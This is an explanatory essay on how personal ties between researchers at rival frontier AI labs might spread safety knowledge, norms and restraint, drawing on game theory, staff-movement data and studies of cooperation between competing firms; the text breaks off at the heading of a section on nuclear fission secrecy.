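# Cross-lab researcher networks as informal channels for AI safety coordination

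## What does informal coordination between rival AI labs mean?

Informal coordination between rival AI labs means that competing companies adjust their conduct to one another through their employees' personal and professional ties, rather than through a contract, membership body or law. A small example is a safety researcher telling a former colleague which test caught a dangerous behaviour. On a larger scale, several companies could in principle slow down because each has reason to think the others will.

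The rivals are the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) names the four biggest as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which Elon Musk heads. Meta also competes with them. Several of these companies share a history. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about safety and the direction of AI development (정, 2026, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다*). Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and left the board in 2018. By September 2026 he was both competing with the company and suing it.

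Five kinds of tie join researchers across these companies, and any two people may have several at once. Shared training means that they had the same doctoral adviser or started out in the same university group. Past employment is easier to trace because the press covers it. In the summer of 2026, Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Friendship depends partly on where people live. The blog Noahpinion describes a small area of San Francisco where technology workers live in "hacker houses", work side by side and pick up unwritten knowledge. Co-authorship can join people who never had an employer in common. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows outside the labs, have written papers with leading researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Gioino's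 *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026). The loosest tie is belonging to the same research community, whose members attend the same conferences and use the same vocabulary whether or not they have met.

Informal coordination between labs does not amount to goodwill. Chan and Manning used their standing to warn that labs had often run models internally without safeguards, and the history between Musk and Altman led to a court case. People who quarrel can still agree, however. When Amodei called for slower AI development on September 12, 2026, Musk and Altman both endorsed the idea within three hours.

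### Knowledge, norms and restraint

Researchers with ties across two labs might share safety knowledge, such as a method for detecting deception in a model. They might spread a safety norm, a practice that researchers come to expect of themselves and other labs, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. Or they might help establish mutual restraint, where each lab gives up speed, capability or revenue to lower a risk because the other does the same.

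One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a lab would want each one even if no rival adopted it. A good test for deception works just as well if competitors ignore it. Following a norm of testing before release takes time, though a better reputation may partly make up for the delay. Restraint is harder because a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and much of the danger remains while its rivals keep building.

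*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an insider's account of how knowledge and norms spread between labs. Knowledge spreads through publication, when Anthropic publishes a safety technique that other companies can adopt. Norms spread through hiring. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, "X", and reports that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in X. Amodei has a stake in this account and doesn't name X, but the mechanism is believable because the labs compete for the same people. However, it doesn't amount to restraint, since a company that copies a practice to win recruits is still racing.

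Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, doubts that a lab can influence its rivals much by example alone. In a letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh wrote that Anthropic's standards may have little effect on other labs if they and Anthropic don't trust and communicate with each other. EconoTimes reported on the letter in December 2026 in *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs*.

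### Formal, informal and mixed channels

An informal channel connects labs through personal or professional ties. Formal channels are contracts, industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, public commitments and law. In 2018, for example, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time of writing, cite this promise in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) as a response to the danger of a race.

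A formal channel adds a written agreement, someone accountable for it and, sometimes, a penalty for breaking it. The penalty seems to matter a good deal. Askell and colleagues compare two schemes of industry self-regulation in the United States: Responsible Care, in the chemical industry, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice among them. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful, possibly because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Informal channels are quick and often candid, but they have no such monitoring or sanctions, and a researcher who tells a friend what a lab intends to do cannot bind the lab to do it.

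Many real cases are partly formal, because employers approve them. A lab's researchers usually need permission to publish with a competitor's staff, and certainly need it to test a competitor's unreleased model. More than a thousand lab employees signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) describes safety talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that were official company business, which OpenAI's head of global affairs disclosed at a briefing in Washington. Personal ties may have made such talks easier to start, but they did not give anyone the authority to hold them.

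### Two games

Whether personal ties can produce restraint depends on what each lab stands to gain and lose, as two simple games illustrate. In each game, two labs choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to hold back or race. Racing means moving faster, or accepting more risk, than a lab would if its rival were not doing the same. The numbers represent everything a lab cares about, including profit, position and its own survival.

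| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 5 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 5 to the racer, 0 to the holder | 4 to the racer, 0 to the holder |
| Both race | 2 each | 2 each |

In an example prisoner's dilemma, a lab whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back. A lab whose rival races gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is best whatever the other lab does, so both race and get 2 each, although both would get 4 if they held back. More trust between the labs would not change this result. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2. Racing is ahead by 2 − *p*, so even a lab certain that its rival will hold back gets 1 more by racing.

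The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Here, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds, holding is worth 5*p* and racing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 2. Holding is better when *p* exceeds 2/3. A lab that puts this chance at 60% expects 3.0 from holding and 3.2 from racing, so it races. At 70%, it expects 3.5 from holding and 3.4 from racing, so it holds. A single credible conversation with somebody inside the other company could raise a lab's estimate from 60% to 70%.

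Askell and colleagues generalise this arithmetic and derive five factors that favour cooperation: high trust (*p*), a large gain when both labs cooperate, a small loss for a lab that cooperates alone, a small gain for a lab that exploits the other's restraint, and a bad result when neither cooperates. The last four are payoffs, and each moves the threshold. If a lab that cooperated alone in the stag hunt got 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. Regulation, liability for harm and customers who pay more for safe products all change the payoffs. A friendship between two researchers mostly affects *p*, which makes no difference in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

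But the labs interact repeatedly, which weakens this conclusion. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and each will race forever once it has seen the other race. A lab that races first gets 5 in that round and 2 in every later one, whereas it would have got 4 in every round if both had held back. Holding back is the better choice if the lab gives the next round more than a third of the weight it gives the present one. As Askell and colleagues note, a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt. Trust then matters again, provided each lab can see what the other is doing.

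### Common knowledge and verification

Two labs can end up racing even if both would prefer to hold back. Suppose labs A and B both have the stag-hunt payoffs, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will race regardless. A's estimate of *p* can then be no higher than 60%, so A races. Now suppose a friend at B privately convinces A that B has the stag-hunt payoffs. If B doesn't know about the conversation, it still expects A to race, so it races. A can work this out, so it races too.

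The labs here lack common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. Askell and colleagues argue that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, cited creating common knowledge as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Private conversations rarely create it because each one leaves somebody unsure who else has heard. A public statement works better, but even two labs with perfect knowledge of each other's preferences may both race if each expects the other to.

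A promise to hold back is hard to trust because even a lab that secretly plans to race has a motive to make one. In the stag hunt, that lab gets 4 if its rival holds back and only 2 if its rival races. This explains the interest in verification, which means some way for one lab to check what another is actually doing. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier lab give outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for the other labs, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

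Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because serious government penalties stand behind them. Karpf is plainly right about a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where an evaluator's information changes *p* but only a penalty would change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, or in a long series of rounds, checking can affect what labs do even without penalties, and the size of the effect depends on how fast the checking is. If a lab in the repeated game can race for three rounds before its rival notices, it gets a payoff of 5 in each of those rounds, and the weight it must give to each following round for holding to be worthwhile rises from about 0.33 to about 0.69.

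Labs use their strongest models internally before releasing them, which makes it hard for rivals to respond quickly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this delay mathematically for two competing firms. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the firms can sustain a safe pace only if the lag between building a model and deploying it is below a certain limit. With a longer lag, one firm can build too large a lead before its rival can respond. Gossip between researchers might shorten the lag a little, though a rumour is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

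### Which game are the labs in?

Axios calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, because the race is so dangerous for everyone in it. That argument concerns states and applies only partly to companies. A state that loses control of a superintelligence may lose everything, but a company's losses are limited to what it has. Askell and colleagues warn that firms may therefore give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

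Much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which the unsafe choice earns more points in every round. Over the whole race, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Mutual racing therefore leaves both players worse off than mutual safety only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%.

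Fudenberg and Koh reach a more general result. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities run ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pattern from which neither firm gains by departing alone). When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, which means keeping capabilities from running too far ahead of safety. At intermediate risk, both are possible. With one set of values, this intermediate range runs from a disaster rate of 0.5 to 1.0. In their example at a rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival will race no matter what earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up, so it races for a gain of about 1.5%. If the rival would instead slow down once it caught up, the leader's pause would begin a permanently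 safe course, so the leader pauses.

Personal ties therefore matter in a second way. Lab leaders act on the risk they perceive, and evidence of danger that passes between researchers at different labs could persuade executives that they are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Shared safety knowledge would then change the payoffs as the labs see them, without requiring the labs to trust each other first.

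The two-player games understate the difficulty of coordinating because there are more than two labs. Suppose four labs face the stag-hunt payoffs, a single racer is enough to spoil the result for those who hold back, and each lab decides independently. Holding back is then the better choice for a lab only if there is more than a 2/3 chance that all three rivals will do the same, which requires about 87% confidence in each of them. The lab also needs to know what holding back consists of. When the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Berkowitz noted that they had yet to show they agreed on what "slow" meant. 정 reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a common pace for the whole industry. How much one such refusal matters depends on how close behind the refusing company is, since a distant competitor can race for a long time before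 it threatens a leader that has slowed down.

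## How closely are researchers at the leading labs connected?

The leading labs hire heavily from one another, and many of their safety researchers trained in the same few places. These overlaps matter because a private conversation can change one lab's estimate of another only if the two people talking trust each other. One job change can create many such pairs, since a researcher who leaves a team of ten for a rival has nine former teammates at the old lab. Public data show the job change, but not how many of those nine stay in touch with the researcher.

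### Shared training

Some of the ties are older than the labs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and it took on technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Demis Hassabis, who had recently co-founded DeepMind, spoke at FHI's first conference on AI in January 2011, where attendees received an early manuscript of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Jan Leike was a researcher at FHI and has since worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. FHI closed in 2024, but a group blog it started in 2006 had already led to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue.

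The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, publishes something closer to placement data. Its *Our People* lists 22 alumni, seven of whom went to frontier labs: four to Google or Google DeepMind, two to OpenAI and one to Meta. Others joined organisations outside the labs, such as METR, which evaluates frontier models. Some entries are old, but the July 2026 list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* confirms several of them. Rohin Shah was still at Google and Sam Toyer at OpenAI, and the two had overlapped as doctoral students at CHAI for about two years. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's professors, was Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment.

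Fellowships now connect researchers in some of the ways that doctoral groups used to. MATS, a 12-week research programme in Berkeley and London, has trained about 450 people under mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent organisations. By its own count, about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, though that figure doesn't separate frontier labs from other employers. The people they meet there may matter more than the jobs they get afterwards. Of the 72 alumni who answered a 2024 survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through the programme. One alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, studied under Anthropic's Evan Hubinger and now heads Apollo Research, a London organisation that works on technical alignment. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Hobbhahn explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that MATS let them follow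 one another's research before committing to anything.

Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship, which more than 200 people have joined since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts took full-time safety jobs at Anthropic. These hires mostly strengthen ties inside one lab. Links to competitors depend on the fellows who went elsewhere, and Anthropic doesn't break down where they went.

### Movement between the labs

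The best-known figures on staff movement come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used job histories from LinkedIn. Among employees hired at least two years earlier, Anthropic still had 80% at the end of their second year, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

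These numbers are rough, partly because people write their own LinkedIn profiles and some give incomplete dates. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company, so the 64% covers all of Meta. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the retention figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, whose first two years ended before the bidding war of summer 2025. The ratios don't include headcounts, so 8 to 1 could mean eight people and one, or 800 and 100. SignalFire acknowledges that the ratios also partly reflect DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff, which gave it more people to lose.

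The firm's next annual report, SignalFire (2026), gives no new ratios between labs. The best recent figures come from the British company Zeki Data, whose analysis Nolan (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These three competitors took 60% of the leavers, who may still have friends at DeepMind.

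Zeki also calculated how many people each lab hired for every one who left. Set beside SignalFire's retention figures, the results are:

| Lab | Hires who stayed two years | Hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

DeepMind is close to the top on one measure and at the bottom on the other. Timing is part of the explanation, because its ratio of hires to departures was still about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. Growth is another part. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 27% a year at DeepMind. If each lab starts a year with 100 such people and loses 15, then to grow at those rates Anthropic has to hire 167 people, or about 11 for each departure, while DeepMind has to hire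 42, or 2.8 for each departure. The ratios differ fourfold even though people leave at the same rate, so Anthropic's 22 to 1 is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems.

AI hiring has also become more concentrated across the economy as a whole. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to map moves between firms from 2010 to 2022, identifying AI jobs by keywords in their titles and descriptions. The top 10% of hiring firms received 55.8% of the AI workers who changed firms in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the United States, a firm that had already hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to attract about 2.06 times as many new ones.

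The American network in 2022 was organized around hubs. The most connected of its 2,255 firms had exchanged AI workers with 711 others, and the partners of highly connected firms had comparatively few links with one another. Information that workers carry between jobs would therefore pass mostly through a few large employers. But only 72.6% of the most central firms kept their place in an average year, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. These results describe the wider AI job market better than they describe today's leading labs, because the data end in 2022, the most central firms include Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, and the method treats each parent company as one firm, so DeepMind is counted as part of Alphabet.

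Axios describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem in which labs also invest in one another and buy one another's services. But researchers may be sorting themselves between labs by their priorities. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) finds that researchers who care most about safety tend to leave for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it. It concludes that safety insights from Anthropic will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

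The sorting is plausible, and SignalFire's ratios fit it, but the conclusion seems too strong. Even when staff move in only one direction, people at the two labs still know each other, and OpenAI still employs people who worry about the pace of AI. By late July 2026, 330 of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, compared with 533 at Anthropic. Sorting could weaken the channel over time, though. If the people most receptive to a warning leave OpenAI, former colleagues at Anthropic will have fewer useful contacts there.

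### Safety researchers who changed labs

The figures from SignalFire, Zeki, and Li and colleagues don't separate safety researchers from the far larger number of people who work on AI capabilities. Evidence about safety staff comes mainly from individual careers.

Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is the clearest case of a researcher taking a research agenda to another lab. At OpenAI, Leike and Ilya Sutskever headed the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to lead a team working on much the same problem. Fortune (2024) named eight other researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, and two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, were Anthropic employees when they signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic gained expertise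 that OpenAI lost, which is different from a practice spreading from one lab to the other.

John Schulman, one of the eight, has worked at three competing companies. He co-founded OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, and left Anthropic about six months later. By July 2026 he was at Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded. Six months is little time to change how a lab works but enough to get to know people, so a career like this may do more for trust between labs than for the safety practices of any one of them.

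A count of job changes can miss a lot, as Lilian Weng's career shows. Weng led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines with Murati and others. In July 2026 she announced that she was leaving, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health. Days later there was a report, cited by Axios, that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. A count would record this as a safety leader returning to her old lab, even though her new subject is a way of speeding up AI development. Such work may well need somebody who understands the dangers, but the job change alone doesn't show whether she will have any say over them.

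A departure connects two labs only if the person joins the second one, and OpenAI's several changes in safety leadership have not created an obvious link to another lab. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). Saachi Jain held the title of head of safety by July 28. Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, left less than a year after joining (The Irish Times, 2026, *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*).

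A safety team can also break up without anyone leaving the company, and retention figures would not show it. OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. It moved the team's seven employees to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

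Groups of researchers sometimes follow one colleague to a new lab. Nolan reports that after John Jumper moved to Anthropic, two other researchers on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, joined him there. Thirteen of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have now left DeepMind. People who move together already trust one another, which could make it easier to keep their shared habits at a new lab. But each colleague who follows also leaves the group with one fewer contact at the old lab.

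Even a well-documented move between labs is not evidence that a safety norm spread with the researcher. That would require evidence that the new employer lacked the practice before the researcher came, adopted it afterwards, and didn't simply copy it from a published paper. Leike's move doesn't meet the first condition, because Anthropic was studying how people could supervise more capable AI systems before he arrived.

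### What makes moving easy or hard

California law is a major reason researchers move so freely between labs. Non-compete clauses forbid employees to join a competitor for some period after leaving. California has treated nearly all of them as void since 1872, and since 2024 it has also barred employers from enforcing clauses signed elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, so an engineer there can leave one lab and join another within days.

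DeepMind has its head office in London, where the law is stricter. English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate business interest. An employer can also keep a departing researcher at home on full pay during a long notice period, known as garden leave. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes to keep elite researchers. Those clauses would have had much more force in London than in San Francisco. The field changes so quickly that several months away from work makes a researcher's technical knowledge stale, but it probably has much less effect on their sense of which risks a lab should refuse to take.

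Labs that can't forbid researchers to leave offer them money to stay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that top pay rose from as much as $500,000 in 2017 to more than $700,000 around 2023. Competition intensified in the summer of 2025, when Meta was staffing its new Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg often made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to OODA Loop. Amodei refused to match the highest offers, arguing that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. OpenAI responded with large grants of stock and retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million.

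Meta's recruiting campaign partly worked. In the year to August 2025, two engineers joined the company for each one who left, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). But several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. Recruiting has become a large operation at frontier labs. SignalFire found that recruiting and human resources account for 9.2% of staff at six of these labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies.

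Company shares can keep researchers at a lab or draw them to another. Employees usually earn their shares in instalments, a process called vesting, and give up any unvested shares when they leave. OpenAI sped up vesting for new employees, which made its offers more attractive but also meant they would lose less by leaving early. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the prospect of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before the companies went public had contributed to recent departures. A source told Axios that Amodei has expressed concern that some new recruits come to Anthropic for the money rather than its mission. If he is right, recent arrivals may bring fewer convictions about safety than earlier ones did.

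Researchers also move for reasons other than pay, such as computing power or freedom to choose their own work. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its internal research review and imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Zeki's researchers think this may have made the lab less appealing to people who want to publish. The restrictions could also make personal contact more valuable, because a competitor that can't read about a method has more reason to hire someone who knows it.

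Trade-secret law and confidentiality agreements still limit what researchers can say after they change jobs, even when no non-compete can bind them. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing the company, alleging that it used Apple's internal code names to extract confidential information from prospective hires. A lab that fears a similar lawsuit has good reason to tell new recruits to say nothing about their last employer. That instruction would cover how the employer tests for dangerous abilities as well as how it trains its models.

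## How could personal ties spread safety practices between competitors?

Engineers sometimes help friends at rival companies despite confidentiality agreements, and some employers welcome this. Research on steel mills, computer firms, professions and crowds suggests several ways a safety practice could spread between AI labs. Engineers may trade what they know, take it to a new job, learn the same standards in the same places, or act once enough others have. None of this research was on AI labs, so we can only infer how it applies to them.

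### Trading know-how

In know-how trading, employees of rival firms informally share useful technical knowledge and expect favours in return. *Cooperation Between Rivals* (von Hippel, 1988) documents the practice among American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 firms: the four largest, six picked at random, and Quanex, which other firms had described as an exception. All except Quanex routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Some firms even trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment.

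A typical trade starts when an engineer with a problem phones an acquaintance at another firm. The acquaintance answers if the information is useful but not vital to their own employer's position, and if the caller seems likely to help them one day. Nobody keeps a record of these favours, but callers feel strongly obliged to return them. Minimill managers knew about the trades and approved of them as long as they went both ways. Engineers sometimes misjudged what a secret was worth. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a certain shape of steel, until its production staff infuriated the sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade meeting.

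Von Hippel explains the pattern with a model. Two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece earns a firm *R* if both firms have it, and an extra Δ*R* if only that firm has it. When both firms share, each gets 2*R*. When neither does, each gets *R* + Δ*R*. A firm that takes without giving gets 2*R* + Δ*R* and leaves the other with *R*. If *R* is larger than Δ*R*, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and over many rounds sharing earns more than secrecy. With *R* at 3 and Δ*R* at 1, for example, sharing earns each firm 6 and secrecy earns each 4. If Δ*R* rises to 4, secrecy earns each firm 7 and sharing earns 6, so the trading stops. Aerospace engineers described this happening when a big government contract was coming up. They stopped exchanging most of the know-how they had traded freely, then started again after the award.

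For an AI lab, a test that catches a dangerous behaviour probably has a small Δ*R*, since few customers would choose a model because only its maker knows the test. Δ*R* might even be negative. Von Hippel suggests that chemical companies can benefit from telling one another about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic compound. Similarly, an accident at one AI lab could bring public anger and new regulation on all of them. If Δ*R* is negative, a lab gains by sharing the test even if it gets nothing in return.

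The model therefore predicts that safety methods with little competitive value will spread between labs, though less freely just before a major release. A method that makes an AI model both safer and more attractive to customers has a larger Δ*R*, so labs should guard it more closely. Restraint, such as delaying a launch, should not spread this way at all, because engineers don't have the authority to offer it.

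In pilot interviews, von Hippel and his students found know-how trading widespread among aerospace firms but rare or absent among makers of powdered metals. Quanex said that it had nothing to learn from the minimills and that secrecy was normal among the specialty steelmakers it competed with. An AI lab that believed it was far ahead might take the same view. Von Hippel could not check what minimill managers told him about their own trading, but their accounts were detailed and very similar.

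### Changing jobs

AnnaLee Saxenian's book *Regional Advantage* (1994) compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district around Boston. The Open University's *The need for new models* summarises her argument that Silicon Valley companies competed intensely while learning from one another through informal contact, and that open labour markets encouraged people to experiment and start firms. *Review of Annalee Saxenian, Regional Advantage* (Starr, 1995) praises the book for showing how strongly dense communication networks contributed to innovation.

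Economists didn't have the data to test such explanations statistically until about a decade later, according to The New York Times' *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation* (2005). *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, one such test, finds that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates in California's other computer clusters were similar to the Valley's, which suggests that the state's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses played some part.

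That result shows that people moved, but not that they took anything useful with them. Almeida and Kogut come closer to showing this in *Localization of knowledge and the mobility of engineers in regional networks*, which examines which later patents cited important semiconductor inventions. They found that knowledge tended to stay local only in certain regions, Silicon Valley above all, and that engineers' moves between firms influenced how it spread there. Patent citations are a reasonable record of technical ideas, but they don't record beliefs such as whether a company should delay a dangerous product, so the study provides little evidence about safety norms.

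A newly hired researcher can probably set up a familiar safety test within weeks, but executives have to agree to a rule that might delay a launch. Job changes should therefore spread working methods more easily than policies. The spread should also be uneven, since far more engineers move to Anthropic from OpenAI and DeepMind than the other way. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* treats such one-way movement as a benefit because it shifts talent towards the firms with the best innovations. It could be a drawback for safety, because the labs that lose careful researchers may need them most.

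### Professional norms and expert communities

People who never meet can still bring the same practice to rival companies if they learned it in the same place. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983) describes three pressures that make organisations in the same field become alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure leads an uncertain organisation to copy another. Normative pressure comes from the professions, through formal education and professional networks, as Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism* explains.

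If normative pressure is strong among AI labs, labs whose safety staff trained together should adopt similar practices without negotiating over them. But similar practices are weak evidence of such pressure. Two labs may both test for dangerous abilities because their staff share a norm, because one copied the other's published policy, or because both expect a law. Shared training also passes on whatever a profession values, which may not be caution. A generation of researchers who learned that good work means bigger models and faster results would bring that view to every lab too.

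Political scientists have studied a more ambitious form of influence, in which experts change what leaders think their own interests are. Haas (1992), in the *Introduction* to a journal issue, calls these experts an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. When leaders face a technical problem they don't understand, often after a crisis, they ask these experts to interpret it. If the experts then gain positions inside the bureaucracy, their views can outlast the crisis.

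Haas was writing about governments, but lab executives also depend on specialists to tell them how dangerous a model is. The theory implies that safety researchers will have the most influence just after an alarming incident and on technical questions such as how to run a test, and the least where a lot of money is at stake. Haas notes that when evidence is ambiguous and experts divide into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. AI safety researchers broadly agree that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagree about how likely a disaster is and what evidence would show it.

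Experts can have influence despite such disagreement. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who helped establish nuclear arms control as an international idea were several factions with some common ground. It is hard to know how typical their success was. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most research on epistemic communities focuses narrowly on groups of scientists and on single cases. Researchers who study one case at a time may well choose cases in which experts mattered.

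### Thresholds

A group can also fail to act when nearly all its members are willing, because each is waiting for the others. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models this by giving each person a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will. Its main example is a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but the model fits any yes-or-no choice, including whether to sign a public letter.

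A hypothetical group of ten researchers at rival labs is deciding whether to sign a letter. The first will sign unprompted, the second will sign once one other person has, the third needs two others, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first signature leads the second researcher to sign, which leads the third to sign, and so on until all ten have signed. If the second researcher were slightly more nervous and needed two earlier signatures, the first would still sign, but no one else would, because each of them would need at least two. The average number of earlier signatures needed would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

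The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many people agree with a letter. A single conversation with the right person can also greatly change how many people sign. Two researchers now have a threshold of 2, and if a friend persuaded either of them to lower it to 1, the whole cascade would start again.

But friendships can also stop a cascade. In one version of the model, people give more weight to what their friends do than to what strangers do. In the original group of ten, the researcher who needs one signature in ten might have four friends, none of whom has signed. If each friend counts double, one signature counts as only one in 14, so the researcher doesn't sign and the letter stalls. Granovetter simulated friendships in a crowd of 100 people who would all have rioted without them. Under most of the conditions he tried, the most common result was a single rioter.

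Real people are less predictable than the model assumes, and in a big group this helps cascades spread. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran the model but let people occasionally act before reaching their threshold, or fail to act after reaching it. With an average error rate of about 3%, cascades that would have stalled reached everyone in groups of 100 within about 25 rounds, and in groups of 1,000 within about 10. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before. An open letter to thousands of lab employees is more like the big groups, while an agreement between the heads of four or five labs is more like the group of ten, where one person's reluctance can decide the outcome.

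### The attempt to keep nuclear fission secret

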